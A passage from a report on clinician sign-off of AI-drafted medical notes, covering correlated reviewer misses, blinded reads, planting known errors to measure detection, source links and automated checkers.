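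Politeness probably explains some of that remainder. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers gave reports the score for full agreement while criticising them in the written comments. A clinician has no such reason to go easy on a language model. But radiologists also repeat what they have read. Brady describes a classification that attributed 6% of 1,269 radiology errors to uncritical reliance on a previous report, a mistake called "satisfaction of report". That problem could easily carry over to AI drafts.

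In Massachusetts, experienced radiologists contradicted their own earlier reports 32% of the time, so a blinded reading is not a reliable standard for judging someone else's report. Clinicians can use a disagreement between readings to decide where to look, but they need to check the source to find out who was right.

### When both readers miss the same error

If two readers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so both readers will miss more than 9%.

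Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that the two readers miss, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The term before the plus sign is what unrelated misses would give, and the term after it adds the overlap. The second term follows from the definition of a correlation, which is how much more often two events coincide than chance would predict, divided by the product of their standard deviations. A miss with probability *m* has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)).

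If two readers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), 9% of errors get past both. If the correlation is *r* = 0.5, that rises to 0.09 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.7) = 19.5%. The second reader then catches only 35% of the errors the first one missed, although the same person working alone would catch 70% of all errors. If *r* = 1, the second reader catches nothing that the first one missed.

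Published results give an idea of how large *r* is among radiologists. The table uses three tests of independent reading from Geijer and Geijer's review and the breast screening study above. It assumes the two readers are equally good and counts anything either reader found.

| Test | Found by one reader | Found by two | Expected if misses were unrelated | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% | 0.31 |
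| Lung nodules on CT | 64% | 79% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% | 0.41 |
| Breast screening | 63.9% | 68.6% | 87% | 0.80 |

The figure for breast screening is so high partly because the missed cancers include some that appeared between screening rounds, and probably not all of these were visible on the mammogram. Drafts also contain errors that reviewers can't detect from the material they have. If an interpreter mistranslated what the patient said, a second English-speaking reader with only the English half of the conversation will do no better than the first.

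Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. Suppose a drafting tool gets the dose wrong in 5% of notes, and a clinician working alone would also get it wrong in 5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.25% of notes. If the errors were correlated at *r* = 0.5, both would be wrong in 2.6%, about ten times as many. Multiplying two small error rates, as is common in safety arguments for human review, can therefore greatly underestimate how often both are wrong.

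A clinician who reads the AI's draft first loses some independence from it, even if the two would have made quite different mistakes working separately. Reading the draft may still reduce the number of errors that get through, because a draft that is usually right lowers the clinician's own error rate (*m*₂). But it also raises *r*, so the result depends on which change has the larger effect.

### Does it help to answer first?

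The experiments with sham AI results described earlier compared clinicians with and without a machine's answer. Fewer studies show all clinicians the answer but vary when they see it.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 images each. They randomly assigned the physicians to one of two orders. In the human-first order, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. In the AI-first order, they answered with the suggestion on screen, then reconsidered with it hidden. Each physician also received one of four kinds of AI output: a bare prediction, a heat map of the image, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. On average, the AI was right on 9.5 of the 12 images.

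The team called a physician "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Columbia University led the study. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, clinicians were also noticeably more likely to defer if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement.

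This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the groups were small. If the 153 physicians were split evenly among the eight combinations of order and output, each group had about 19, so a 19-point difference is three or four people. The label is also rough. Unaided, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about three-quarters of them would have misdiagnosed all of the two or three images the AI got wrong, even without its influence. This affects both orders equally, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the measure noisy.

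Final accuracy hardly depended on the order, differing by about two percentage points (95% interval −9 to 5). These results are compatible, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time lose little accuracy by deferring to an AI that is right about 80% of the time. Their low starting accuracy also explains much of another reported result, that wrong AI advice did not reduce physicians' accuracy, since their accuracy could not fall much further.

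The experiment had few cases in which a clinician knew the answer and might be persuaded to abandon it, which is the situation more relevant to sign-off.

A Yale study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026), used notes instead of diagnoses. After a simulated visit, 104 first-year medical students each wrote a note. Of these students, 47 volunteers received an AI scribe's note of the same visit only after writing their own, and they submitted a second note that drew on both. Raters who didn't know which version they were reading scored ten parts of each note.

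Nine of the ten scores barely changed, but the score for the chief complaint, the line that states why the patient came, got worse. The number of students with a fully acceptable entry fell from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7. A good entry had to say how long the symptoms had lasted, and only 8 of the 47 AI notes did so in that section. Some students apparently replaced a complete line of their own with the AI's shorter one.

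With ten comparisons and a p-value of 0.05, this could be chance. If it is real, writing first doesn't fully protect people from a draft's omissions, even when their own note contains the missing fact. More than half of the students said the AI note left out important details, so they had noticed the general problem.

Talwalkar suggests that writing their own notes first may have preserved the students' reasoning. The study can't establish this, because no group saw the AI note first. It also scored the quality of the notes rather than the errors in them. The students wrote a full note before opening the AI's, and doing so in a clinic would remove the reason for having a scribe.

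### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence that AI can replace a second human reader comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader.

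Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44.2% less reading (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*). But screening can find more cancers without finding the ones that matter, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

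Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published that result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore ruled out the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard reading, and both groups had a specificity of 98.5%.

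This is a good reason to use AI in breast screening, but it is not evidence that clinicians catch errors in AI drafts.

The radiologists in the MASAI trial examined every mammogram. The software gave them a score and other support, but they still had to interpret the image, whereas a clinician can sign an AI-drafted visit note without opening the transcript.

The software also sent the riskiest cases to two radiologists. In ordinary sign-off, one person reads every draft, whether it records a sore throat or a change of blood thinner.

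Most importantly, the trial compared whole systems, so AI-supported screening could have done well because the software was accurate, even if radiologists rarely corrected it. To find out how often they corrected it, researchers would have to look at cancers that the software rated as low-risk. In a separate cohort, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. In MASAI, one radiologist would have read each cancer case with a lower score, with that reassuring score attached. The headline results don't show how well radiologists did on those cases.

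Screening programmes can count the cancers they missed, because most of them eventually cause symptoms, but nobody keeps a register of wrong doses in signed notes.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the readings independent. The radiologists could not see the AI's results, and a mammogram that the AI scored above a set risk level went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.09). Sign-off lacks this independence because the reviewer sees the AI's draft before reaching an answer.

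### A blinded read for clinical notes

A clinic could adapt that arrangement to text without asking the clinician to write a whole note. It would work like this:

1. At the end of the visit, before the draft opens, the clinician records four things: medicines started, stopped or changed, with doses; allergies; key findings, including whether there was a physical examination; and the plan.
2. Software matches this record with the draft, treating "5 mg twice daily" and "one 5 mg tablet morning and evening" as the same.
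3. The clinician sees only the differences, in three groups: items missing from the draft, items that appear only in the draft, and items that conflict.
4. For each difference, the clinician checks the transcript and corrects whichever version is wrong.

The note in the previous section gave apixaban as 2.5 mg twice a day instead of 5 mg. To catch the error by reading the note, a clinician has to be suspicious of a dose that looks normal. If the clinician has already entered 5 mg before seeing the draft, the screen shows a conflict and they only have to respond to it.

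The method should help most with omissions, because the software flags what is missing. It would also expose the invented examinations in notes of telephone calls, if the clinician had recorded that no examination took place.

For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose 5% of drafts contain a wrong dose and 5% of clinicians' own entries do too. With *r* = 0.2, the formula gives about 1.2% of notes in which both are wrong. Ordinary sign-off that catches a third of the errors would leave a wrong dose in 3.3% of notes. The blinded read would leave fewer errors as long as *r* stayed below about 0.65 and clinicians settled every difference correctly, though the Yale students' chief complaints suggest they won't always do so. No published trial appears to have tested this design on AI-drafted notes.

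The main objection is the extra time. Fifty words take roughly 25 seconds to dictate and over a minute to type. If the clinician spends 30 seconds on the record and 15 on the differences, 20 visits in an eight-hour day add 15 minutes of work, about as much time as scribes saved in the study of five US centres.

Clinics could reduce the time this takes in two ways. Clinicians already enter prescriptions in the ordering system, often before they see the draft, so the software could compare those medicines with the ones in the draft without adding to the clinician's work. A clinic could also limit the full procedure to visits with a new or changed medicine. If that were one visit in three, the time needed would fall to five minutes a day.

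Dictating the four items to the scribe itself would be even quicker, but if the software transcribed Cetraben as cetirizine in both records, comparing them would not reveal the error.

The independent record would take a different form for other documents. For a patient's message, the physician could write one line before opening the draft, giving the most likely cause, the most dangerous one, and how soon the patient needs care. A physician who wrote "possible ketoacidosis" would be unlikely to send the draft reply about a stomach bug that Biro's experiment used. The doctor who signs a discharge summary may not have been there for most of the stay, and would then have to go through the chart to produce an independent record. In radiology, a blinded read means interpreting the whole scan before seeing the draft, so the draft can save only writing time.

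Several kinds of error would still get through:

- Errors outside the four fields. The note that gave a grandmother's breast cancer to the patient's mother would pass, as would most invented names and dates.
- Facts that both the clinician and the draft left out. If the patient mentioned an allergy and neither recorded it, there is no difference to show.
- Mistakes that the clinician shares with the source, such as an interpreter's mistranslation.
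- Statements that are faithful but medically wrong, such as the daily methotrexate, if the clinician doesn't spot the danger.

A draft that matches the physician's own diagnosis could even make these errors harder to catch. A physician who thinks a child has a stomach bug, and then finds the same diagnosis in the draft, may take it as a second opinion and see less reason to reconsider.

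## Planting known errors to measure and sustain attention

To measure how many errors its clinicians miss, a hospital needs drafts with known errors. It could plant these errors itself, which researchers call seeding.

A hospital might plant errors in AI drafts to measure how many errors clinicians catch. It might also do so to help them catch more, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A few planted errors spread across many clinicians are enough to measure the catch rate. Too many would distort the result, because clinicians who expect errors may review differently from usual. To change how clinicians review, the hospital would have to plant enough errors for them to notice.

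### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have used a technology called threat image projection to plant fake threats for decades. The idea is older than airport screening; Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent writing in 1964 about similar suggestions for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at a European airport:

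1. The software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, at a random position. It did this to 2.9% of bags.
2. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item.
3. A message immediately shows whether the software had planted an item. If it had, the item disappears and the screener inspects the bag's own image again. If it hadn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
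4. The software records a hit or a miss. The screener's score is the share of planted items they found.

Rapiscan Systems' *Threat Image Projection*, a manufacturer's description, says that screeners can see a report after each session and that supervisors can compare screeners and change how often the fake items appear. EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

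Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these items with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score, the odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher. The scores are therefore some indication of how well people find real threats. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, while the average score for planted items rose to about 90% over the four years.

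Some of the planted items are probably too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners considered 34% of such images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The share was 65% when the software had put the item among loose objects in a tray and 8% when it had put it in a bag.

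The rise in scores doesn't show that planting threats improves detection, because screeners may have improved through experience or training, or learned to recognise the stored images. The airport had no comparison group working without planted items, so its data support threat image projection as a measurement tool but provide little evidence on whether it keeps screeners attentive.

### Bursts of frequent targets

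Laboratory experiments provide better evidence on whether planted targets help people find real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. After 300 training images, each volunteer searched 1,000 images without feedback, and 2% of these contained a weapon. The experimenters inserted a burst of 40 images at each of ten points during the search. Half the images in each burst contained a weapon, and volunteers were told whether each answer was right.

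When the bursts were included, people missed no larger a share of the weapons in the ordinary images than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with weapons from images without them stayed about the same, so the bursts mainly made them more willing to report a weapon.

The bursts added 400 images to the original 1,000 and used 200 planted weapons to help people find 20 others. At that rate, a clinician who signs 20 drafts a day would have to review eight more.

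Bursts also improved sensitivity in two later experiments, one with cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical samples, and one with newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' gains carried over when threats became rare again. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, so the effect of a single morning burst would probably not last through a clinician's day.

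*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a constant supply of planted targets instead. It simulated breast screening with students and compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, keeping the workload equal. The planted targets raised overall prevalence from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, detection rose, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and readers did not get better at telling targets from non-targets. The researchers had hoped to move on to a clinical trial, but they advised against one.

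Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with simpler images. People searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Adding 50 displays with feedback improved detection of the Ts in the original 250. It helped about equally whether the added displays came in one burst, with a T planted in half of them, or were scattered throughout, with a T in every one. False alarms stayed rare, perhaps because a T is easy to tell from an L once a person looks at it. Plausible errors in drafts are harder to tell from correct statements, so the breast screening result may be the better guide.

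When Becker's team had people search for two letters but planted only one of them, people got better at finding only the planted letter. Wolfe's team found something similar in 2007. Seeing water bottles often didn't help people find rare guns, although seeing one kind of tool often did help them find another kind. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore help reviewers catch wrong doses but not omissions.

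Feedback can also reduce detection. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people more reluctant to report anything, and this shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every image, probably because nearly all of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. In Wolfe's experiment, people received feedback only during the bursts, when it confirmed that targets were common. Caruso and colleagues mostly compared different experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, their result suggests that clinicians should get feedback on planted errors but not a message confirming each sound draft.

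### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors can also show roughly how many real errors reviewers missed. Biologists use a similar method to count animals. Suppose a biologist marks 40 fish, returns them to a lake, and later catches 28 fish, of which 16 are marked and 12 are not. The catch includes 40% of the marked fish, so it probably also includes about 40% of the unmarked fish, which means the lake held about 30 unmarked fish.

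The software engineer Harlan Mills applied this idea to program errors. McConnell (1997) gives the formula:

real errors in total = (errors planted ÷ planted errors found) × real errors found

Suppose a hospital plants 40 errors in a batch of drafts, and clinicians correct 16 of them along with 12 real errors. The estimated number of real errors is 40 ÷ 16 × 12 = 30, so the clinicians missed about 18, which are now in signed documents.

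With only 40 planted errors, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for a detection rate of 16 in 40 runs from 26% to 55%. If the true rate were 55%, the 12 corrected errors would imply about 22 in total, with about 10 missed. At 26%, they would imply about 46 in total, with about 34 missed.

This range is still too narrow because it treats the 12 real errors caught as fixed. If there were 30 real errors and clinicians had a 40% chance of catching each one, they might easily catch 9 or 15. Allowing for this variation widens the range for the total to roughly 17 to 55. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct limits for Mills's method.

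The hospital also has to decide which edits corrected a real error. The editing logs described earlier include many changes made for style, and assessors may disagree about which edits to count. If a strict assessor counted 12 corrections and a lenient one counted 40, the formula would give estimates of 30 and 100 real errors. The planted errors should therefore meet the same standard as the real ones. If the assessor counts only errors that could affect care, the hospital should plant only errors of that kind.

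### When planted errors are easier to find

The formula assumes that clinicians are as likely to catch a planted error as a real one. If they aren't, the estimated total is wrong by the ratio of the two detection rates. Suppose clinicians catch 40% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. The 12 real errors they caught would then come from a total of 60, not the estimated 30, and they would have missed 48 instead of 18. The hospital couldn't detect the mistake from its own numbers, which would be the same in both cases.

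This can happen even if each planted error is realistic, because the mix of planted errors may differ from the mix of real ones. The table divides the same 40 planted errors into two kinds.

| Kind of error | Planted | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible slips | 20 | 14 (70%) | 7 | 10 |
| Omissions | 20 | 2 (10%) | 5 | 50 |
| Both kinds pooled | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12 | 30 |

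Estimating each kind of error separately gives a total of 60 real errors, while the pooled calculation gives 30. McConnell advises planting errors of every kind and severity, but a hospital would also have to calculate the results for each kind, which takes many more planted errors. The estimate of 50 omissions here is based on two catches and has a range of about 17 to 180.

Software inspectors have also estimated the total number of errors without planting any, by comparing what two reviewers find independently. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in inspections to 1992. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. When some errors are easy for everyone to find, the reviewers overlap more and the estimate falls. With 6 shared errors,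 it would be 20. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) reports that the method's assumptions don't fully hold for software, and that it underestimates the number of remaining faults.

Both methods therefore tend to make review look better than it is. To check for this, a hospital could have experts compare a random sample of drafts with their sources before clinicians review them, then see whether the clinicians catch real errors as often as planted ones. Expert checking is expensive, but the hospital would need it only occasionally, to calibrate the estimates from planted errors.

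### A protocol for clinical drafts

A fake gun in an X-ray can't get onto a plane, because it exists only in the image. An error planted in a draft is part of the text that the clinician signs, so it could reach a patient. Any hospital that plants errors in live drafts needs safeguards against this. The following design adapts the airport procedure:

1. **Plant after generation.** The drafting tool finishes its draft, and the hospital stores the original. A separate program then makes a copy for the review screen and changes one fact in it, such as a dose, or deletes one. It checks the change against the source to make sure that the new version really is wrong, and records its place and kind. The source itself stays unchanged.
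2. **Keep the copy out of other systems.** The altered copy exists only on the review screen. Ordering, coding and messaging software can't read it.
3. **Record the first attempt.** The clinician edits the draft as usual and presses the button to sign. The program records whether the planted error is still there.
4. **Block release.** The altered draft can't enter the record or go to the patient, whether or not the clinician caught the error. If the program can't tell whether the clinician has restored a deleted fact, it treats the error as still present.
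5. **Give feedback.** The screen shows the planted error beside the correct passage in the source. The program restores the original wording there and keeps the clinician's other edits. The clinician then reads the draft again and signs it.
6. **Log everything.** The log holds the original draft, the altered copy, the final text, the kind of error, the time spent and every other change the clinician made. Before release, software compares the final text with the log once more to make sure that no planted error remains.

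If the program fails, or the clinician doesn't return to the draft, the hospital discards the altered copy and puts the unsigned original back in the queue.

The second reading in step 5 matters because a planted error could distract the clinician from a real one in the same draft. If satisfaction of search affects the reading of text as it does the reading of X-rays, some clinicians would find the planted error and skim the rest.

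The hospital could measure ordinary review by planting errors in about 1 in 50 drafts and pooling the results across a department. Fifty clinicians who each sign 20 drafts a day would together see about 100 planted errors in a five-day week.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that a planted error could stay in a patient's record and cause harm. Suppose a department signs 50,000 drafts a year, plants errors in 1,000 of them, and its safeguards miss 1 in 1,000 planted errors. One planted error a year would then reach a record. If 5% of the drafts contained a real error and clinicians caught a third of them, about 1,670 real errors would also reach records that year. Planting errors would need to prevent only a few of these to reduce harm overall. But the hospital would have introduced the planted error deliberately, and a patient harmed by it would have good reason to object even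 if the average patient was safer.

Even with release blocked, a clinician might tell a nurse the planted dose before signing, or remember it later. The hospital could reduce this risk by keeping urgent messages and very dangerous errors out of live seeding and testing them in simulations instead.

Another option is to plant errors only in practice drafts about invented patients. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggested that a radiologist might benefit from a short warm-up with frequent targets before starting work. Similarly, a clinician could review ten practice replies before opening the inbox. No planted error could then reach a patient, but the clinician would know the drafts were a test, so the results would be a poor measure of ordinary review.

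**Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors.** Airport screeners sometimes do, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could end up looking for signs that an image was projected instead of looking for weapons. A language model can write a planted error in the same style as the rest of a draft, which makes it less likely that clinicians will spot the error by its style. They could still learn other patterns, such as that planted errors are usually about medicines. The hospital could base its planted errors on real ones found in earlier audits, and keep changing them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the planted images, especially the easy ones, when the average score approaches 90%. The hospital could also show clinicians a mixture of planted and real errors and ask which are which. If they do better than chance, they can recognise the planted errors, which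 then need revising.

**Planting errors may increase false alarms and reviewing time.** The signal detection model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how much. It assumes that the reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and weighs misses and false alarms equally, and that 5% of the drafts contain a real error. The table also assumes that the reviewer responds to planted errors exactly as to real ones.

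| Drafts with a planted error | Real errors caught | Real errors missed per 1,000 drafts | False alarms per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 34 | 6 |
| 3% | 41% | 29 | 12 |
| 15% | 62% | 19 | 36 |

Planting errors in 15% of drafts prevents 15 misses but adds 30 false alarms, so it reduces harm only if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. That is a reasonable assumption for wrong doses but doubtful for minor details. Planting errors at the rate airports use would have a much smaller effect on both misses and false alarms. At the opposite extreme, Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which putting a target in 98% of simulated bags led people to raise more false alarms.

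The effect of planted errors on review time is hard to predict. Becker's volunteers took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target when the experiment included planted targets. In one of the breast screening simulations, that time rose by about 69%, from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds, but in the other it barely changed. A clinician who read every draft 8% more slowly would lose little time, but a 69% slowdown could cancel out the time that drafting saves. Some extra time is unavoidable, because a clinician who has been skimming must spend longer on a draft to check more of it.

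**Staff may feel tested**, and planted errors do test them. The hospital should tell staff in advance that it plants errors, how often, and who sees the results. This needn't remove the benefit, because the students in the breast screening experiments knew about the planted targets and their purpose, and still became more willing to report a target.

Individual scores would be a poor basis for discipline in any case. At the airport, each screener had to see about 100 planted items before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, as long as the items were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% when scores have consequences, which took an average of 214 items. A clinician who signs 20 drafts a day, with errors planted in 1 in 50, would need 50 working weeks to see 100 planted errors and more than two years to see 214. The numbers for clinicians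 may differ, but a hospital could reasonably show clinicians their own results in private and judge only the department's overall results.

Bainbridge objected that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. The hospital could publish the tool's real error rate separately, so that clinicians don't blame the tool for planted errors. But Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, so clinicians who discount the planted errors completely may also lose the benefit.

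Seeding could also make clinicians trust a draft too much. If the system lets them sign without a warning, they know no planted error remains and may conclude the draft is correct. Buser and colleagues describe the same danger at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no planted item. They recommend frequent covert tests in addition to planted items. For drafts, the closest equivalent to a covert test is the expert check of a random sample.

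### What hospitals have tried

No published trial appears to have planted errors in AI drafts that clinicians were signing for real patients, and no hospital appears to have reported doing so routinely.

The closest work with AI output comes from radiotherapy at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, used an automated system to plan treatment for 20 prostate cancer patients. They deliberately entered a wrong prescription or an unusual safety margin around the target in five of the plans, and five physicists then reviewed all the plans. The errors imitated mistakes by the person instructing the system, not by the AI. In an earlier experiment at the same centre, reported in *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists each reviewed ten automatically generated plans, half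 of which contained planted errors. Neither experiment planted errors in a clinic's daily work.

In the closest precedent in live care, Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal screening work. They used the cases to measure detection and kept cancers rare, so the experiment can't show whether planted cases help radiologists find more cancers.

A trial could randomly assign clinicians to review drafts with or without planted errors. It would have to compare the share of real errors each group caught, because only one group would see planted ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that share from 33% to 43%, researchers would need about 370 real errors in each group, or more if some clinicians were much better reviewers than others. At the error rate in the Fox census, experts would have to check about 1,200 notes per group against their sources to find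 that many errors.

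## Source links, automated checkers and training

Planted errors and blinded reads both add a step to sign-off. A hospital can instead keep the same steps and try to make them easier by giving clinicians better tools, more training or more time. Each helps with a different part of review: reading the draft, reaching the source, noticing the error or correcting it. Most tests of these remedies have measured speed, satisfaction or the tool's accuracy on its own, and few have counted the errors that reviewers catch.

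### Source links

A source link connects a statement in a draft to the passage it is based on. It mainly helps the clinician find the source, though seeing the two texts together also makes discrepancies easier to notice.

In the New York experiment, edited AI drafts still contained more invented content than the doctors' own versions. NYU Langone later linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. It also planned a randomised trial of the tool, measuring note quality and charting time. The hospital does not appear to have reported how many errors clinicians catch with the links.

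Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe one way to make such links:

1. Software splits the summary and the clinical note into sentences.
2. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software links each summary sentence to the closest sentence in the note.
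4. It classes the match as verified if the similarity is at least 0.70, where identical sentences score 1.

When the clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the note opens at the matching sentence.

A draft sentence can be similar to its source and still contradict it. "Apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day" and "apixaban 5 mg twice a day" differ by one number, so the software would probably class the match as verified. A clinician would see the right dose only by clicking through to the source instead of trusting the classification. The interface also shows only one source sentence at a time, so if a draft gives two events in the wrong order, the clinician may have no way to check.

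In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 divide each summary into claims and match each claim to a source passage. A wrong link can make a false claim look supported. Clinicians checked 159 of the links and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

The same team ran the study that comes closest to testing whether source links help people catch errors. Twenty people, most of them from a patient advisory council, answered questions about medical notes with the note and an AI summary in front of them. In four of the questions, the summary contained a real GPT-4 error. People answered 70% of these correctly with links and 12.5% without, and took 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. They were no more confident in their answers with links.

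That is a large effect, but each of these questions concerned a point on which the summary and the note disagreed. The experiment shows that links help people who are already checking a particular fact, but it didn't measure how often clinicians would check one before signing.

Other studies suggest that people often don't check the sources. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. When the physicians had an AI summary with references to the source notes, they answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone. They were right 88.0% of the time when they used the summary and 86.4% when they used only the record, so using the summary did not measurably reduce accuracy. But the researchers planted no errors, and a physician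 who answers from the summary alone will repeat any mistake in it. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and physicians suggested showing them when the reader hovers over the text, so better placement might increase their use.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. Clickable sources made people less likely to accept its wrong answers and more likely to accept its right ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. The questions weren't about clinical documents, and the researchers cite another study in which people rarely clicked on source links.

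Forty-six doctors and medical students tried the interface built by Parambath and colleagues and rated its usability at 86 out of 100 on average, but the study did not measure whether they caught errors. The participants said they wanted to check statements that were important or unexpected. A plausible error doesn't look unexpected, so they might check it only if the statement seemed important, as a dose might.

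A link that starts from a statement in the draft can't reveal an omission. If a note leaves out a patient's allergy to an antibiotic, there is nothing to click. Links from the source to the draft could help. In the prototype built by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the reader can hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. A missing fact would be among the unhighlighted passages, but so would everything that doesn't belong in the note, which is most of what people say in a consultation. The team didn't test whether readers could find omissions this way.

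### Highlighting and confidence flags

Highlights and confidence flags help reviewers notice possible errors by marking which statements to check. Kim and colleagues describe several studies in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of an AI answer or added phrases expressing doubt. Only some versions helped people decide when to rely on the answer.

In their own experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained statements that contradicted each other, and people were less likely to accept those answers. They suggest that software could highlight such contradictions. In a clinical note, this would help with the grandmother's breast cancer that the scribe also attributed to the mother, but not with a wrong dose that appears only once.

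Flags can also make people less likely to catch unflagged errors. In the mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, detection software failed to mark some cancers. Readers using the software found fewer than half as many of these cancers as readers without it.

Whether flags help overall depends on how many errors they cover. Let *f* be the share of errors that the tool flags, *a* the share of flagged errors that the reviewer corrects, and *u* the share of unflagged errors that the reviewer still catches. The detection rate is then

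*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u*.

Suppose reviewers catch 33% of errors without flags. If flags reduced their detection of unflagged errors as much as the software did in the mammogram study, they would catch about 15% of those errors (*u*). If they also corrected 85% of flagged errors, the tool would have to flag more than about 26% of all errors to improve on ordinary review ((33 − 15) / (85 − 15)). If it flagged a smaller share, reviewers would catch fewer errors than they do without it. Clinicians may respond differently to flags in text, and nobody appears to have measured *u* for AI drafts.

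### Checking statements against the record

An automated checker is usually a second language model that compares the draft with the source and flags errors. It can read the whole draft and search the source, leaving the clinician to judge the flags and correct the text.

VeriFact, developed at Stanford, divides a draft into separate statements, retrieves relevant passages from the patient's record and uses a model to check whether the passages support each statement. Its judgments matched those of clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement among the clinicians was 88.5%, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026).

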